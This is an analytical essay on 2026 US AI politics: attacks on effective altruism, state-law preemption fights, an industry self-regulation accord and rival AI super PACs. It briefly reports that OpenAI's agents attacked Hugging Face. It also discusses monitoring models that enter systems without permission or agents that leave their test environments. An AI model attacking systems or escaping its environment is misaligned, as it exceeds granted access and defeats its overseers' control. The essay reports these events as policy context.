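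In May the New York Post claimed that the movement had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in leading newsrooms. Awesome Capital's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded* (2026) reproduces the article's opening, which singles out the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, partly because he asked readers to donate. He made that request openly, in his column.

The events of the summer made the subject much more important. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 9 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Three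 days later Dario Amodei called for slower development in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis broadly agreed with him.

On 14 September, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported the next day that the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 17 September the administration was running a campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

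The timing shows that Amodei's essay provoked the officials. Effective altruists had warned about AI for more than a decade, and Sacks had attacked their donors for almost a year, but the slogan came within three days of the essay. Amodei's call for a slowdown, which his rivals supported, threatened a policy that Trump cared about. Officials could use the movement to explain why so many people in the industry had suddenly asked for a slowdown.

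The memo followed a week later. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it was circulating inside the White House, though its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network, and called its family ties, including Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, "The Anthropic knot". The memo also covered abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without connecting any of them to Dario Amodei.

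Trump had Amodei to dinner on 27 September. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) describes a second hostile brief, of unknown origin, that Amodei's opponents prepared for Trump to read beforehand. It attacked Amodei for his ties to Democrats, his quarrel with the Pentagon and his predictions about jobs. Curi's account of the brief does not mention effective altruism.

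### Is there a hidden network?

In October, the Stanford Review made the most detailed case for a conspiracy. It claimed to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face attack, the open letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. Most of its evidence consists of links between people, and these vary greatly in strength.

| What The Stanford Review reports | What it establishes |
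|---|---|
| Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, a new non-profit, supported the open letter | True, but the letter itself credits both groups |
| Guidelight's Page Hedley spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025 | A real career link to the movement |
| Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | Nothing about the letter: the fund closed more than a year before Hedley joined Longview |
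| Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack, has taken money from Coefficient Giving | A real funding link |
| Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used to work at Coefficient Giving and co-founded an EA group at Berkeley | A real career link |
| Redwood's founder, Buck Shlegeris, once dated Caroline Ellison of FTX | Nothing about AI policy |
| Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills in July, had taken donations from Anthropic | A possible common interest, but no sign of an exchange |

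Some of the links are doubtful. The newspaper ties Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, to effective altruism through an earlier job at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, it calls a "fellow effective altruist". It offers no evidence for that description. Crawford is known for "progress studies", the study of how to speed up technological and economic progress. In 2021 he asked users of the EA forum to help him find the central disagreement between their community and his own, which suggests that he did not consider himself an effective altruist. The article also leaves out Adler's years as a safety researcher at OpenAI, a much more obvious reason for him to worry about the company's models.

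The newspaper also writes that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders. Tallinn co-founded the institute, but Max Tegmark was its president when it lobbied the European Parliament in 2022. The mistake makes the network look more centralised than it is.

The best evidence concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of AI dangers, were among three people who reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Somebody probably told them to expect it, though they could have found it through the Journal's article. Coxon had clearly planned his publicity, and he probably had help. People who resign in protest often do, and it doesn't mean that he made up his reasons.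 Twenty-seven members of Congress then reposted the thread. He had accused Anthropic as well as OpenAI, an odd choice for a campaign alleged to serve Anthropic.

The word "premeditated" is also wrong because the events began with an attack by OpenAI's own agents, which nobody in the movement could have planned. Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure and five days before the open letter. Advocates seem to have reacted quickly to an event that supported their case.

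The number of people who signed the letter is also hard to explain by the movement's reach. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for the EA conference in San Francisco. The conference drew at most 45 people from the five leading laboratories combined, equal to about 3 percent of the number who signed. Many sympathisers don't go to conferences, so the movement's share of the signatures was surely higher, but hundreds of the signatories probably had no tie to the movement.

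The newspaper makes one fair point, about disclosure. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack came from investigators in one small professional circle with common donors, and readers of their findings should know that. But OpenAI chose the investigators, and it had no reason to favour friends of Encode, which it had subpoenaed a year earlier to find out who was paying its critics.

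### Did the movement buy policy?

Critics have published several totals for the movement's spending, which measure different things. Sacks's figure of $1 billion covered spending on AI risk over many years. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* counts $1.25 billion from six "EA-aligned" grant-makers in 2025. The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, counted $5.9 billion over six years, including general support for left-of-centre causes.

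Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for 2025 were only 28 percent of Compact's figure for that year, and much of the rest presumably paid for work on poverty, disease and animal welfare. So none of the totals show what the movement spent on a particular law. The earlier cases also count against the charge, since Biden's order left out licensing and Newsom vetoed the bill that the movement's money had done most to produce.

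The accusation also applies to the other side. In September 2026, Axios (2026) cited a New York Times finding that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz were the largest donors to the midterm campaigns so far. Both sides spend money because they expect it to affect policy. Voters can reasonably dislike this, but they have no reason to dislike it only when effective altruists do it.

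The use of front groups is a more serious charge. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces the history of Humans First, which held a cross-party meeting in a New York church hall in March. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally on 6 January 2021. The group had grown out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, whose early money came from Open Philanthropy. Some of Trump's allies called it "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. Kremer replied that the group had separated from the center before she joined and had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz.

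Nobody has shown that she is wrong about the money, and some of her allies had worried about AI long before they met her. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed the group's May letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Bannon had warned his podcast audience a year earlier that AI could cause mass unemployment, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). He was reacting to a prediction by Amodei, so Anthropic did influence him, but through a published interview.

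Irreplaceable, a protest group launched on 28 August 2026, has a weaker defence. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the group was offering student organisers $2,000 a week to prepare walkouts at more than 100 colleges. The group named no donors on its public pages. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also worked for the Center for AI Safety, and a fellowship that had trained him said the group originated there. Protos doesn't know who paid for the campaign. But a group that pays its organisers and presents itself as a popular movement ought to disclose its funding, especially when it demands openness from AI companies. The secrecy also makes it harder for Kremer and others to convince people they are independent.

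### Does regulation favour Anthropic?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is plausible in principle. A rich company can afford safety staff and lawyers more easily than a new rival can, and a general slowdown would help whichever companies were ahead when it started. Anthropic also has an unusually close relationship with the movement's main funder. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, someone who had made that move wrote that Anthropic's commercial interests hardly affected what they argued for inside the company. A reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them, which is a good reason not to rely on anyone's sincerity when judging a policy.

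The policies do not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. SB 53 puts most of its duties on the largest developers, so it spares the small rivals that capture would normally harm. Anthropic's largest competitors endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, which they would have had little reason to do if it mainly helped him. Anthropic has also lost a lot because of its positions, including through its exclusion from Pentagon work. It would give up a lot more in a slowdown, since its revenue was on course for an annual rate above $100 billion, more than ten times that of a year earlier, according to *AI's man of the moment* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan.

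The newsletter thezvi makes another argument against the claim of capture, pointing out that AI companies discourage their staff from talking publicly about extinction and that the most worried employees often feel they must resign before they speak. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a company could profit from its chief executive's careful warnings and still dislike alarming remarks from its engineers.

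Axios thought both sides could be accused of hypocrisy. Anthropic says it fears a technology that it raises billions to build. Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from technology investing, and by December he was being criticized for his own AI holdings, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Very few people in this dispute could argue about regulation if a financial interest were enough to discredit their arguments.

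### An unrepresentative ideology

Compact objects on philosophical grounds, arguing that people have stronger obligations to those near them and that effective altruists treat this preference as a defect left over from evolution. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made a political objection. Yáñez-Richards of the news agency EFE quotes him comparing AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because, in his view, both let a small enlightened group restrict everyone else for their own good. Some Democrats also dislike the movement. One donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

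The criticism of the philosophy has some basis. Most voters would probably reject Peter Singer's argument about distance if it meant treating a stranger abroad exactly like a neighbour. The movement's members are also younger, more male and further to the left than Americans in general. But the memo's author exaggerated. Giving money to prevent malaria does not put foreigners above citizens, and people who want to protect future generations usually want to protect people alive now from the same disasters.

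The memo called Singer the movement's philosophical authority. Singer replied in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that this overstated his importance, and complained that its author had dug up his most controversial statements on unrelated subjects without showing that they had influenced anyone. He cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists in which 61 percent would have spent the movement's resources on present suffering and 35 percent on long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Singer added that he had never been an "AI doomer" and had often criticised the attention some members gave to extinction. The movement does not have a single ideology to impose if even its founding philosopher disagrees with its best-known position on AI.

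The Centre for Effective Altruism took a milder tone. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them", and that the movement could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, attributed the attacks to the movement's success, because it had grown large enough to influence the world. Khaleej Times, which published the AFP report, also quoted a geneticist at an EA conference who believed that nobody would take AI risk very seriously without the movement's pioneers. Sacks makes a similar claim, but the geneticist was grateful for the movement's influence.

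Anthropic responded by distancing itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei had said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, called it "not a theme of the organization". The company says Dario Amodei is not an effective altruist but sympathises with some of the movement's principles. This is probably accurate, but it doesn't address critics who object to ties of money, marriage and friendship.

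### What the administration was doing meanwhile

Officials attacked the movement while adopting part of what it had asked for, the testing of new models before release. Platformer wrote in May that what Sacks called the doomer industrial complex had come to include "a growing number of federal agencies". Weeks earlier, Trump's officials had pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency.

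In August the White House invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies to discuss a new framework for evaluating advanced models. According to an Axios report that Techdirt quotes, the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Techdirt called the plan "more or less" Biden's, but done less carefully. Six weeks later the president told Huang that the danger was a hoax.

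He then signed a self-regulation agreement with technology executives, and on 4 October announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, The Economist described several groups competing to influence Trump. It said Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles had long recognised the risks, while Sacks and Huang opposed regulation and had so far had the most influence. The slogans came from one side of a dispute that the administration had not resolved.

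In September, the administration and its opponents disagreed mainly over who should be in control. Trump accepted testing that was voluntary for companies and that his officials could run privately. He rejected laws, published results and any deliberate slowdown, all of which also had supporters outside effective altruism.

### Voters and officials

Large majorities of Americans wanted what Trump was rejecting. Singer cites an Ipsos poll, published in March, in which 66 percent agreed that AI development should slow down. The Economist reported that by October nearly eight in ten, including Republicans, wanted to slow or stop the development of powerful AI, and more than 90 percent wanted limits and controls. The questions may have differed, so the two polls do not prove that opinion shifted that much. Still, they show that the movement's best-known request in 2026 was popular, though its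 philosophy may be unusual. That is enough to answer the charge that an unrepresentative sect was behind the demand for regulation.

The pollster David Shor found that 64 percent of voters thought AI could well threaten humanity's survival, so Adelstein's 2025 remark that ordinary people did not share the billionaires' fears was out of date. Effective altruists may be partly responsible for this, but by then voters had also heard about the Hugging Face attack and warnings from the industry's own leaders. Shor also found that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, even after rising as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Many people who told pollsters they wanted a slowdown would not have chosen a candidate on that basis.

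No published poll seems to have measured whether attacks on effective altruism changed anyone's mind. Indirect evidence suggests they had little effect. A September poll reported in Formosa Deportiva's *As White House shields the AI gold rush*, a reposted news story, found that 57 percent of Americans thought Trump had handled AI poorly, up seven points from March. Most voters had probably never heard of the movement, so using its name as an insult was unlikely to sway them. They cared more about data centres, which they could see and whose electricity they feared paying for.

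Republican candidates seem to have reached the same conclusion. Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, warned them in September that "unqualified support for building more AI data centers is a losing position". Salon's *Trump thinks AI needs its own "Force" now* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, went further and backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in his state. He also wanted AI development slowed while the government worked on safeguards. This was close to the position that the Defense Department was calling un-American.

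The label had more effect on officials, though even there its effect is hard to separate from that of the feud with Anthropic. Hegseth used it to describe the company's refusal, and the memo's author used it to connect Amodei with things conservatives disliked. It may also have made some Republicans suspicious of Kremer's group. But the White House had removed Collin Burns from the US institute because of his work at Anthropic months before the memo, and Trump was willing to dine with Amodei three days after Axios reported on the memo.

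Congress paid the label even less attention. That autumn a subcommittee of the Republican-led Senate held a hearing on rogue AI and called METR's president, Apollo Research's chief executive and Kokotajlo as witnesses. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, brought a slide about the Hugging Face attack. According to a sympathetic observer whom thezvi quotes, every senator there thought the country needed new legislation and stricter liability for AI developers, and one asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI to improve itself.

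## Federal preemption and the 2026 election spending

By the autumn of 2026, senators from both parties wanted new rules for AI developers, but Congress had not passed any frontier AI law. It had spent much of the previous 18 months arguing about whether to override state AI laws. Technology investors who favored overriding them set up a campaign network for the 2026 elections, and Anthropic became the largest known donor to a rival network. Effective altruism played some part in provoking the industry's campaign, but the companies' own interests and other state laws explain more of it.

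### The moratorium and the executive order

The first attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters put into Trump's main budget bill of 2025. It would have removed the state laws without replacing them with federal rules. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out. Leicht's essay on the politics of AI safety, *The Flood*, describes the alliance against the moratorium as "almost impossibly broad". It included unions, child safety groups and right-wing populists as well as AI safety advocates, and no group of donors could have produced such a large majority by itself.

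That November, Republican lawmakers circulated new wording that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the lawmakers tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

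Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. Trump also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". The threat applied only to the part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme not needed for building networks. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

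An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument within days of the signing. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections to each later step.

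On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework that had no legal force. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comments on a policy statement claiming that existing federal law displaced some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state laws. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

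Six months after Trump's order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May, although the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it.

### The lawsuits over Colorado and Minnesota

The administration's best-known lawsuit concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which would have required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law before it took effect. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the company argued that the state was violating the First Amendment by forcing it to change the output of its chatbot, Grok, and that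 Colorado was regulating conduct in other states.

The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later with a different argument, that the law's exemption for systems used to increase diversity violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the department's civil rights division, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*.

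No court ruled on these claims before Colorado replaced the law. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower version that relies largely on notifying people, and EPIC complained that it removed important testing requirements. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but Polis had expressed "reservations" about the original act when he signed it in 2024, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the FTC chose the original act as its example in July, two months after the state had repealed it.

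In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to produce fake nude images of real people. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban while the case continued. Neither lawsuit was about catastrophic risk, the subject of the laws that EA-linked groups had helped write.

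### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In exchange, it offered the states' supporters federal duties for the largest developers that were very similar to those in California's SB 53.

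The draft used SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, its definition of catastrophic risk and its deadlines for reporting incidents. It also required an independent audit every six months, a requirement that California had dropped. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The draft would also have established the US institute in law and given it the job of licensing the auditors.

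The duties and the preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarking AI-generated content.

Unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), who said that tying the states' hands would be "a generational mistake". Carson also co-founded Public First, the election network that Anthropic funds. One of ARI's advertisements against Trahan ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.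 Leicht, who liked the draft, complains that the campaign ignored what the draft would have done for safety.

The drafters split the original draft into separate bills because as many as eight committees could have claimed it. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that the House Science Committee approved 11 of them in July, though none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan as a co-sponsor. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). SB 53 gives no official that power.

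As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding obligations on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which displaces only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as the June draft did, New York could still enforce its 72-hour deadline under a federal floor, but not under ordinary preemption.

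Trahan had not released the new text by the end of November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. A floor would give the industry much less than it wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the question of whether a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork of state laws they have now. CCIA claims full preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

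The argument over the states' role has also divided Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who has proposed a law on safety plans and incident reports, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

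### The White House accord

While Congress was considering these bills, Trump asked the companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026 he and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI.

The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including whether the models entered computer systems without permission. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that the monitoring worked, and a board committee would receive both sets of findings.

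Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If an auditor finds that a company cannot tell when its agents leave their test environment, the accord has the auditor report this to the company's own board, which is supposed to make sure the problem is fixed. The accord does not require anyone to tell the government or the public, and a company that does nothing faces no penalty. But if the company had said in its SB 53 safety plan that it would monitor for this, California could sue it for failing to follow the plan.

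The accord calls for outside audits, which SB 53 does not require. But it names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies are to agree on standards among themselves, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. It also applies only to companies that sign. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The accord does not displace any state law, and its text suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Amodei could therefore sign it without giving up his case for legislation. Trump presented it differently, praising the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

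### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC that supports a single, light set of national AI rules. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm together gave it $50 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Its funding totaled $125 million, according to federal records that Scripps News reviewed. Smaller donors included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and investor Ron Conway, who had reportedly lobbied Newsom against SB 1047.

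The network has separate committees for the two parties, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats. A related non-profit, Build American AI, uses advertisements to ask Congress to replace state rules with a national standard.

The founders of Leading the Future copied a method that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races, and its preferred candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000. Its advertisements focused on local voters' concerns and often did not mention cryptocurrency. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Andreessen and Horowitz were among Fairshake's largest donors, and that one of its communications advisers, Josh Vlasto, also worked for Leading the Future.

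### Public First and its undisclosed donors

Carson started Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The group opposes preemption and supports candidates who want stricter oversight of AI. Carson said he had to respond to the industry's attempt to "replay the crypto battle", and called Leading the Future, the industry's earlier network, "the forcing function".

The Public First network raises money mainly through Public First Action, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. The non-profit funds three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Anthropic, which has extensive ties to effective altruism, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and had given it at least $40 million by October, half of the $80 million that Scripps News found it had raised.

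Before the summer primaries, the only other named donors were six people who had given directly to the super PACs. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, a researcher there. Michael Cohen, who studies AI policy at Berkeley, gave the most, $500,000. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* describes the donors as a group as linked to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community. It doesn't specify a tie to the movement for any of these three, so the firmest link is that two of them work for Anthropic.

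Transformer's main complaint was that Public First Action had undisclosed donors. Anthropic had given its first $20 million on the condition that nobody use it to influence federal elections. But Public First Action had passed $5.5 million to its super PACs, so at least that much had come from other donors, whom voters could not identify. Transformer found this embarrassing for a group whose first policy aim was "Accountability and Transparency". Leading the Future disclosed all its donors, although Build American AI did not. The criticism carries extra weight because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is on the AI safety side of the dispute.

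Public First Action replied that its policy was not to comment on donors, and that it was amplifying the public's demand for safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were "trying to buy". Cohen told Transformer that the arrangement seemed "pretty standard". Other political groups do use it, but that is a poor defence for people who want AI companies to disclose more than the law requires.

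Public First says it put more than $63 million into the midterms. If Anthropic attached its condition to all $40 million it gave, the other $40 million that Scripps News counted could not have covered that spending. Public First must then have raised much more from others late in the campaign, or included issue advertising that does not legally count as election spending. Anthropic may also have given its later money without the condition, and voters cannot tell which explanation is correct.

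### The Alex Bores primary

Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for an open seat in Manhattan. Think Big ran advertisements accusing him of hypocrisy for criticising ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, because he had once worked for Palantir, which sells software to ICE. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and pointed out that Lonsdale, a founder of the company, was helping to pay for the attacks.

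Bores at first thought the industry's hostility was helping him. Anthropic's employees had given his campaign $168,500 by February, and an Anthropic researcher was the only 2025 donor to Dream NYC, a separate super PAC supporting him. A government accountability group later raised concerns that Dream NYC was too close to his campaign.

Leading the Future eventually spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. Molly White's lower figures probably covered fewer committees or an earlier date. Bores lost in June.

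Bores lost even though the side supporting him spent almost twice as much as the side opposing him. Leading the Future's attacks may have been more effective, or he might have lost even without them. The best-funded attacks on him were about something other than AI, so the primary was not a referendum on AI. Other legislators could still see his defeat as a warning. In February, Doug Calidas of ARI had said that members of both parties were "scared" the industry would repeat what Fairshake had done.

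The victory also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a plan to give another $25 million. Conway distanced himself from the group in October and said he would not donate again. Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC formed to oppose the network, also launched in June. The race made AI safety donors more willing to spend.

### The November results

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both AI networks claimed success.

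| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided at the time of the count | 10 |
| Share elected | 85 percent | 59 percent |
| Spending per candidate | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

These success rates reflect the networks' choice of races more than the effect of their money. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. A group that backs 44 candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning, and four more in even races, should expect about 42 winners even if its money never changes a vote. With 17 candidates in even races, a group should expect eight or nine winners, and would get ten or more almost a third of the time by luck.

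The counts also leave out some of what the networks cared about most. The defeat of Bores may have been Leading the Future's greatest achievement, but it is not among the 41 wins because he was not its candidate. Public First spent nearly a quarter of its money on that one loss. Both networks mostly stayed out of the general elections, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Many of their winners in November therefore owed more to the national mood than to either network.

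Some winning candidates may not support the AI policies their sponsors want. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the largest beneficiaries of Leading the Future, called for "federal guardrails". The network also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules.

The industry backed the losing candidate in one of the few competitive general elections it entered. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost to a Democrat in a state Trump had won by 18 points. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending on her at $4.1 million, while Miller and colleagues give $4.8 million and attribute it to a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future.

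Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws. Wiener wants federal safety standards with independent checks, fines and whistleblower protections, much of which he had tried to get into SB 1047. Rutinel made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign. Colorado's law dealt with discrimination, so Public First's support extended beyond effective altruism's traditional concerns.

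Voters were worried about AI. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds said it would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Weeks earlier, AI had ranked 22nd of 39 issues in David Shor's polling. Both results can be right, because exit poll respondents rated AI together with data centres and could call several issues important, whereas Shor ranked issues against each other. The exit poll is good evidence of anger at the industry, but it does not show that voters had adopted effective altruists' fears about extinction.

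### Did effective altruism provoke the industry?

There is some evidence that the EA movement provoked the Leading the Future network. Andreessen's firm led the campaign against SB 1047, a bill that EA money had helped to produce, and then became one of the network's two largest known donors. The network chose a writer of frontier safety legislation as its first major target. In February its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned against giving up America's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers", which sounds like a reference to the movement. The earlier bills could have provoked the network, but Public First's money could not have, because Carson founded Public First in response to the network.

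But the investors had other reasons to organise. Andreessen and Horowitz had billions of dollars invested in AI companies, and they had already seen at Fairshake that this kind of spending could win elections. They would have wanted allies in Congress wherever the state bills came from. By CCIA's count, states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, only a handful of which were frontier laws.

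Colorado passed the broadest of the early state AI laws, and National Law Review traces the concern that sweeping state AI laws would hurt innovation to that act. The federal government took legal action against Colorado's act and Minnesota's nudify ban, but not against SB 53. At the December panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave children's online safety as his example of a confusing patchwork, since some states require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they may keep to do so. People who worry about discrimination, fake nude images and children's use of the internet would have pressed for these laws even without effective altruism.

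Data centres gave the industry another reason to seek political protection. Leading the Future concentrated its spending in Georgia, New York and Texas, where companies are building many of these centres. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which monitors election spending, told Scripps News that the main motive was to find candidates who would either allow data centres or deregulate AI.

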